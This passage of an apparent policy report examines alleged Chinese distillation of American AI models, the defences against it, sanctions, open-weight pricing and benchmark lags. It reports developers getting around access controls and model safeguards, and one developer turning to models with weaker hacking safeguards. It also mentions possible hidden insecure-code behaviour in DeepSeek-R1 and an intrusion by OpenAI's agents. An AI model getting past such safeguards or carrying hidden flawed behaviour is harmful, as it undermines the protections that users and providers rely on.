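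Some newer evidence suggests that reasoning carries over more widely than chat answers did in 2023. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the company's own distillation research, which found large gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had allegedly collected. Distilled models also became more capable in biology and hacking, even when the examples contained little about either. Anthropic gives no scores for these experiments, and it has an interest in the result. But the finding is plausible, because student models in 2026 start from much better base models than those of 2023 and learn from reasoning instead of finished replies.

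Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training a model, and post-training is the later refinement. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the updates that Chinese companies release between flagship models. Limits on compute affect the pretraining of the flagships. The experiments support this division.

### The companies' accusations

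OpenAI said in January 2025, soon after R1 came out, that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. OpenAI later said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

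Anthropic has published the most detail. On 23 February 2026 it said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so they allegedly got access through resellers. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September its count for Alibaba was more than five times as high.

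| Developer | Disclosed in February | Disclosed in September | Period of the September count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
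| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, but they are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. Anthropic also accused SenseTime, an image-recognition company, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

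Anthropic made all of these attributions itself. It says it has high confidence in them, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic is well placed to know who was using its service, but it cannot see directly what happened to the answers afterwards.

The counts are also a poor measure of how much training data anyone obtained. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi reportedly sent surveillance records and working passwords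 to an American company. If the allegation is true, Moonshot used some of the traffic to give its customers answers from a better model than its own, even if it later trained on those exchanges too.

### The government's accusations and the replies

In an April 2026 memo, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios described campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

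On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA went further in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies worded their claim about state involvement carefully. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them.

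The agencies also objected to DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it excludes the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said at the time that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research. Adding the price of the teacher model's answers would probably not raise it by much, since answers are cheap to buy. The larger omission is the cost of building the teacher model, which someone else paid.

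The advisory's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. But the only distillation case involving Fable in Anthropic's September report is Z.AI's. Fable 5 was also on sale for only four days in June before the government's order took it offline until July, the month Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could have used it in the last stage of K3's training but is unlikely to have used it in the main run.

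The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and a spokesman dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data included pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore collect some of a leader's outputs from the web without querying the leader's models.

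### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026. These documents are better evidence than the accusations in one respect, because the people who wrote them were describing their own work. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for AI agents working together on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

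The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies have built software to automate distillation and hired specialists to prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

The documents show that the practice is common, but the examples are mostly modest. By February 2026 GPT-4o was nearly two years old and well behind the frontier, and the researchers used it to teach smaller models particular skills. The examples reveal little about how the best Chinese models caught up. The government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package that supports distillation in manufacturing to make AI cheaper to run, but a factory could distil a Chinese model instead. The practice is not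 illegal, and developers outside China use it too.

### Main reason or one factor

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each side had an obvious interest in its answer.

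Anthropic's position is close to the official's. It argues that people are wrong to treat Chinese progress as proof that chip controls don't work, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also says distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. That last claim is only partly true. The leader's chips produce the teacher's answers, and fine-tuning a student on a few thousand answers takes very little computing. But pretraining a good student and running reinforcement learning take a lot, so a follower without chips could not make much use of the answers.

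The best evidence against the official's claim is an experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning, and its score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The base model may have absorbed some American models' outputs from the web, but the training clearly did not require a teacher model's solution to each problem. Chinese developers have also published architectures and training methods that outsiders can test, and these reduce the computing needed regardless of whose data is used.

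Other evidence suggests that distillation plays a large role. In DeepSeek's own comparison, it raised a mid-sized model's score by 25 percentage points more than reinforcement learning did. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which a company would be unlikely to do if it regarded distillation as marginal. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, which distillation could partly explain.

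Neither the timing nor the volume of the alleged campaigns shows how much distillation helped Chinese developers. The campaigns began in late 2024, when Chinese models were improving quickly, but OpenAI had just shown that reasoning models worked and DeepSeek was about to publish a method for training them. Any of the three could explain why the models improved when they did. In the February figures, MiniMax sent Claude about 87 times as many requests as DeepSeek did, but it did not become the stronger developer. That might mean that distillation matters little, or that Anthropic had detected a small part of what DeepSeek was doing.

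A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with American outputs and once with the best substitute, because a developer cut off from Claude could still pay people to write examples, do more reinforcement learning, or distil another model. In early 2025, Berkeley researchers used an open-weight model from Alibaba as the teacher for a $450 reasoning model, one of the cheap replications that VentureBeat lists. Chinese developers can use each other's open-weight models in the same way. Losing access to Claude therefore sets them back by the difference between Claude and the next best teacher, which is less than everything they learned from Claude.

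On present evidence, distillation probably helped Chinese developers considerably with reasoning and with agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. Nobody has shown that it was the main reason they caught up. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

### Countermeasures and their effect

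Developers defend against distillation by looking for groups of accounts that send large volumes of similar requests, checking the identity of suspicious customers, and sharing what they find with each other and the cloud companies. They also try to make outputs less useful for training, mainly by hiding the model's full reasoning. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues altered a teacher model's reasoning text so that student models learned less from it, but stronger alterations also made the teacher's answers worse.

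The September advisory similarly recommended that companies subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A business that depends on a model for its accounts or its medical research might reasonably refuse to buy from a company that did this.

Some measures have worked. Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills and gave up because the model's safeguards made the results too poor. Z.AI's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, which summarises a Reuters report, Moonshot similarly turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and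 Anthropic's became harder to use. One company's defences may therefore send distillers to its competitors, and they reduce distillation overall only if the models still available to train on are noticeably worse.

### The delay of GLM-5.5

Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, the best-known sign that these measures may have slowed a Chinese developer. The company had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas chips put that in doubt. It did not immediately comment on the delay.

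This is thin evidence for a claim about a whole industry, because only one unnamed person blamed the safeguards, and only in part. The Business Times reports that GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4. A jump of that size could delay any developer, especially one short of chips. The chip rule does not explain the original delay very well, though, since it took effect only on 19 November. GLM-5.4 came out four days later, so the safeguards had not stopped Z.AI from improving its existing models, where Chan expected their earliest effect.

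If American outputs were the main source of Chinese progress, models trained after the safeguards improved should fall behind most in reasoning and agentic coding, and less in general knowledge. A chip shortage should hold back all three. The two restrictions arrived within months of each other, so their effects will be hard to separate, but models from developers that rely less on overseas compute than Moonshot does should provide the clearest evidence.

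### The threat of sanctions

Developers have little recourse under American law. The law firm Winston & Strawn, cited by VentureBeat, says a copyright claim over a model's outputs would be difficult because copyright requires a human author and OpenAI assigns its outputs to the customer. A developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to enforce the judgment against a company in China that had bought access through resellers under false names. Writers and artists also accuse American developers of training on copyrighted work without permission, which makes it awkward for those developers to object when others train on their models' outputs.

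Washington has therefore threatened penalties of its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation amounting to theft. The Entity List is BIS's trade blacklist. That month, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. It is unclear whether copying outputs is legally theft, so this offer committed Beijing to very little. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

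Just Security proposes penalizing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in stages. The United States would first put them on the Entity List, then use emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and finally cut them off from the American financial system. At each stage it would state what the companies had to do to have the penalties lifted. The main danger is that China could retaliate by restricting exports of the heavy rare earths on which American industry depends.

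Z.AI's record is a reason to doubt that the first stage would work. BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, under the name Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic says Z.AI was distilling Claude a year and a half later. A company that has already lost legal access to American chips has little more to lose from being listed. The later stages would do more harm, particularly to a company that wanted customers or investors abroad.

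### Selling answers and selling training data

Distillation is hard to stop because the distiller wants the same answers as every other customer. A clear explanation of how to fix a program is worth paying for and is also a good training example. Providers can tell distillers from other customers only by who is asking and how often, and a patient distiller can buy transcripts from people who had honest reasons to ask.

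The leader earns very little from the outputs that rivals train on. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 5,000 tokens, and Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $19 million. Some of that may never have been paid, since Anthropic says that resellers often used stolen cards and credentials. Frontier developers spend billions on the computing behind those answers, and they could not make up the difference at any price ordinary customers would accept.

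A leader can avoid distillation of its best model by not selling it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. But Anthropic still needs the income from models that anyone can buy. Holding a model back for six months would make followers wait up to six months longer for its answers. It would also give OpenAI or Google six months to win customers. If either of them sold a model that was nearly as good, Chinese developers could distil that model instead.

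## Open-weight release as a way to weaken a leader

Most of the Chinese developers that American companies accuse of distillation also publish their own models' weights. Anyone can then download a model that competes with the leader's product, run it and sell access to it. Developers rarely say they release models to weaken a stronger rival, but a free model can cut the leader's revenue and help its smaller competitors.

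### How a free model limits what a leader earns

Customers will not pay much more for a model than a good substitute costs. The table gives July and August 2026 prices reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) and The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. A million tokens is about 750,000 words.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
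|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Closed | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI (Zhipu) | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open | $0.87 |

GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, are probably the closest pair in ability. Li Jianian, a Los Angeles entrepreneur who runs GLM-5.2 on a local server, finds it as good as Claude for about 70 percent of his daily work, according to The Business Times.

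Suppose a company buys a billion output tokens a month and uses Sonnet 5 for everything, at a cost of $10,000. If it moves 70 percent of the work to GLM-5.2, it pays Z.AI $3,080 and Anthropic $3,000, and saves 39 percent. Anthropic could try to keep all the work by cutting its price. If the company would pay $1 more per million tokens to avoid switching, Anthropic could charge at most $5.40 per million and would earn $5,400.

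The better choice for Anthropic depends on k, its cost of producing a million tokens. Anthropic earns 300 × (10 − k) dollars above cost if it holds its price and 1,000 × (5.40 − k) if it cuts it, so the cut is better if k is below about $3.43. Its revenue from this customer falls by 70 percent if it holds its price and by 46 percent if it cuts, even though Z.AI sells nothing in the second case. The analyst Nick Patience (2026) similarly argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set prices without winning market share.

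The example leaves out the price of input and assumes that Anthropic charges the same for easy and hard tasks. A leader can limit the damage by selling a cheaper model for easy tasks and keeping a high price on its best one, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A cheap closed model would put similar pressure on the leader, but its owner could raise the price later. Any cloud company can run GLM-5.2, so if Z.AI charged more, customers could move to another host. Competition between hosts should keep the price near the cost of computing.

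Lower revenue would shorten the lead only if the leader then bought less compute, and the effect might be small. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, losing a fifth of its compute would set the leader back about one month (ln(1.25)/2.48 years).

Smaller competitors gain more directly. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Anysphere put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and at $1,339 with the work split between Composer and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The comparison comes from Composer's seller, but it shows how a free model can help a small firm take work from a leader. SpaceX, which had already merged with xAI, has since bought Anysphere, so Moonshot's release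 also helped a much larger American developer.

### Why developers give models away

Meta explained its commercial reasons for releasing open weights more openly than most. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, summarises Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay, published with Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg argued that businesses wanted to adapt models, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He put the cost of running the largest Llama model at about half that of GPT-4o. He also pointed out that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue as it would a closed developer's.

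Economists call this commoditising a complement. A company benefits when products people use alongside its own become cheap, and Meta uses AI to improve social networks that earn money from advertising. Zuckerberg also resented Apple's control over what Meta could build on phones, and did not want another company to have that power over AI. Nvidia has a similar motive for publishing its Nemotron models. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips.

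The Chinese developers have given various reasons for releasing their weights. Graylin attributes Alibaba's releases to its cloud business and DeepSeek's to recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage. Z.AI has earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, a service that is easier to sell to customers who have already tried the model for free. Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, wrote in 2025 that publishing Kimi K2 brought the company attention and outside help with the software.

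A company could release open weights for any of these reasons without planning to weaken OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek's low prices in 2024 first set off a price war among Chinese companies, which Liang said he had not intended. Open release also suits a developer short of chips, because other companies can supply the computing for its users. The Chinese government has encouraged open release, and its 2025 plan for global AI governance called for cross-border open-source communities, but the companies had sufficient reasons to release their models without that encouragement.

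### The American response

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. The larger runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-5 two days later as a closed model, so gpt-oss competed with OpenAI's cheaper products more than with its best one.

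Meta became less consistent about releasing weights. It kept the weights of Muse Spark private at its launch in April 2026, then published a different model, Muse Glimmer, in August, when Zuckerberg urged Washington to lower barriers to open models. In October it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either October release, and that Muse Spark Open, which is free, will be good enough for many customers who might have paid for Muse Wonder.

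The US government has supported open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Good American open models could win users from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they would also push down the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. A government that wants its leading companies to stay far ahead has to accept that they will lose some revenue if it also wants to influence which free models people use.

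### Who uses open models

Meta counted a billion downloads of Llama by March 2025, but one user can download a model many times and never use it. Platforms that pass customers' requests to many models provide a better measure of use. On Vercel, one such platform, DeepSeek's share of usage rose from 1 percent in April 2026 to 17 percent in May, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. Open models processed 13 percent of Vercel's text in April and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. On OpenRouter, a similar platform, the three most used models in October were Chinese.

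These figures overstate the popularity of open models in the whole market, because both platforms attract developers who compare prices and switch often. They omit, for example, a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. But large organizations use open models too. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and Reuters found that an American government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

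American open models have been less competitive on price. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told The Business Times that the United States lacked a good offering for customers who want a cheap model they can control. Chinese open models also appeal to customers abroad for reasons besides price. After the June order against Anthropic, the former Commerce Department adviser Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that more countries would prefer Chinese open models, at least at the margin, because they wanted AI that Washington could not switch off.

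### Lower prices and growing revenue

The leaders have cut their prices. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced cuts of 80 percent for one GPT-5.6 model and 20 percent for another. Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 and cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the investment research company Morningstar that the price of a given level of performance fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents.

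Open models were only one cause of falling prices. Better chips and software make every model cheaper to run, and the closed developers also compete with each other. Hindustan Times reported in June that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them too, and that it believed its earlier computing contracts would help it win a price war.

Revenue has held up much better than prices. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from about 147 percent to 45 percent. Effective price pressure might explain the slowdown, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, customers' worries about data retention and possibly a seasonal dip. Reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, and it turned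 out to be closer to $50 billion, but this corrected an overestimate and didn't show a decline.

Vercel's figures show that in August, open models processed most of the text Vercel handled, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of what Vercel's customers spent. Companies apparently used open models for most of their routine work and kept paying for Claude where mistakes were expensive. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that customers have built Claude's coding tool into their testing and compliance systems, so switching takes more than finding a model with a similar benchmark score.

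A leader can also earn most of its money before open models catch up. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. A shorter lag would give Anthropic less time to charge a premium, even if customers valued its models as much as before.

Anthropic also does not yet depend on revenue to pay for chips. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Cheap rivals could restrain it sooner by making investors doubt its future profits. That danger is serious because Anthropic has promised at least $417 billion for computing since late 2025, about six years of sales at its third-quarter pace. It could not easily reduce these payments if prices fell faster than usage grew.

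### Whom withholding delays

When a developer publishes a model to weaken a competitor, other people bear most of the harm from its misuse. Commey notes that such a release can therefore benefit the developer while harming society. He models when keeping a powerful AI system closed serves the public interest.

The model concerns AI that is useful for both attack and defence, such as software that finds security flaws. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes. They might steal the weights, distil the model or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, with a yearly rate λ_S for the adversaries and λ_D for the defenders. The average wait is then 1/λ years. If ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, a group's expected discounted time with the capability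 is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A increases with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey's illustrative values are λ_S = 0.95, λ_D = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35. With these values, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years, and A is 0.18 discounted years higher for adversaries.

That condition alone does not justify publishing the model, because publication also helps opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute, and no one can undo it. Commey therefore compares four policies, counting the benefits of access as well as misuse and permanent harm. With his main set of values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before publishing it. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then minimally restricted release.

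The ranking depends heavily on the assumed values, none of which Commey estimated from data. He tested 2,048 combinations of them. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 percent. Permanent control was best in 7.7 percent when he narrowed the ranges of the values and in 32.3 percent when he widened them. He chose the ranges himself, so these percentages are not probabilities.

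Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption fails when another developer releases an open model, because both groups get it on the same day. If comparable open models appeared once a year on average, they would add 1 to both rates, and the adversaries' advantage would shrink from 0.18 to about 0.05 discounted years. Withholding a model would then affect both groups less. The model leaves out competition between developers, so it can't show whether a release would slow a leader or make a race more dangerous.

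### Openness and the closeness of a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that greater openness would mostly be beneficial in the short term. Around the arrival of advanced AI, however, he thought that publishing source code and scientific results could keep competitors close together. A leader with only a small advantage might then lose it by taking any precaution that delayed its system or limited its performance. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and goals, which would not help rivals in the same way.

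In the full-information version of the race model that Bostrom developed with Armstrong and Shulman, published work that halves the leader's lead also halves the leader's safety effort, unless the leader was already far enough ahead to take full precautions.

Publishing weights should narrow the gap between the leader and its followers less than publishing methods would, because a follower can run the model without learning how to train the next one. But Chinese developers often publish both. Free models might also narrow the gap by pushing down prices, which would leave the leader with less to spend on compute. The gap could instead widen if some followers used a free model and stopped training their own.

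People who worry more about concentrated power see closeness between competitors as an advantage. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that broad participation helps researchers find errors, and proposes a shared research institute with enough compute to work near the frontier. He does not support unconditional openness. The institute would let more scientists test advanced systems, but Bostrom's concern would apply if it also published frontier methods.

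### A release reaches every rival

Meta tried to keep Llama from its strongest competitors through a licence that required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask for permission to use it. That could stop Google from building Llama into its products, but not from studying how it worked. Meta also could not control who else used the model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model, although the licence banned military use.

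The strongest rivals may gain the most from an open release, since they have the chips to run the model and the researchers to learn from it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so a small company can download the weights but will probably rent the model from a large cloud provider, possibly one that also sells its own models.

Developers and governments can withhold future models, but they cannot recall weights that have already been released. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced Chinese AI. Such limits could end the supply of new models, but Airbnb could keep its copy of Qwen. The pressure on prices would fade as the old models became outdated, but any harm from a dangerous capability could continue for as long as someone kept the weights.

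### The debate over restricting Chinese open models

The US government has considered limiting domestic use of Chinese open models. The Commerce Department drafted rules in summer 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Kimi K3 and White House staff changes revived the idea in 2026. The options included sanctions, security warnings and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they hosted. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models.

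Supporters of restrictions fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese AI, and that the models could contain hidden flaws. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own computers. This is plausible because nobody can reliably inspect billions of weights for a hidden behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, though it did not establish that DeepSeek intended this. US officials also worry about the effect on prices. Kyle Chan says they fear that strong Chinese open models will make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their investments.

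Opponents answer that a ban would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote in July that losing these models would raise start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept access. They cited a survey in which nearly half the founders used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American company had improved, as Anysphere did with Kimi. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive users to places where nobody can monitor them.

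Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on commercial models classed the attack commands as offensive and blocked their analysis. The company completed the work by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines. An American open model of similar ability would have served as well, so the example supports open models in general more strongly than Chinese ones in particular.

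Both sides of the debate over open models have money at stake. Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies signed a letter defending these models, and many signatories sell chips or access to them. OpenAI later signed it too, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

By November 2026 the administration had imposed no general restriction. Officials were instead discussing requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. Disclosure might embarrass a few well-known companies, but it would leave the cheap models on the market. A ban would raise costs immediately. Unless an American open model replaced GLM-5.2, the company in the worked example would again pay $10,000 a month, while a competitor in Canada could do the same work for $6,080.

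## How far behind followers are and how fast they catch up

A free model can take much business from a leader only if it is nearly as good as the leader's products. In most 2026 measurements, the best open-weight and Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The testers used different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower had caught up.

### How testers measure the gap

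Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled results and counted an open model as level with the best model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these trials.

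Open models lagged closed models by an average of four months. The average rose to six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but in spring 2026 this made little difference. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above Alibaba's best closed model at 150.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

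The US Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

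p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

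*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Anthropic model on the short tasks and a seven-month-old one on the networks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

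CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to GPT-5.2 in general ability, which implies a lag of six months, and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, which implies a lag of four. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* evaluates its successor, GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index restricted to hacking.

| Follower | What the tests covered | Lag in months | Source |
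|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |

### What the scores can hide

Developers know the public benchmarks and can train for them, deliberately or not. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen.

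CAISI is part of the US government, which imposes the chip controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly constant gap while CAISI showed a widening one. But a Norwegian researcher, Håvard Tveit Ihle, got a similar result to CAISI's. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

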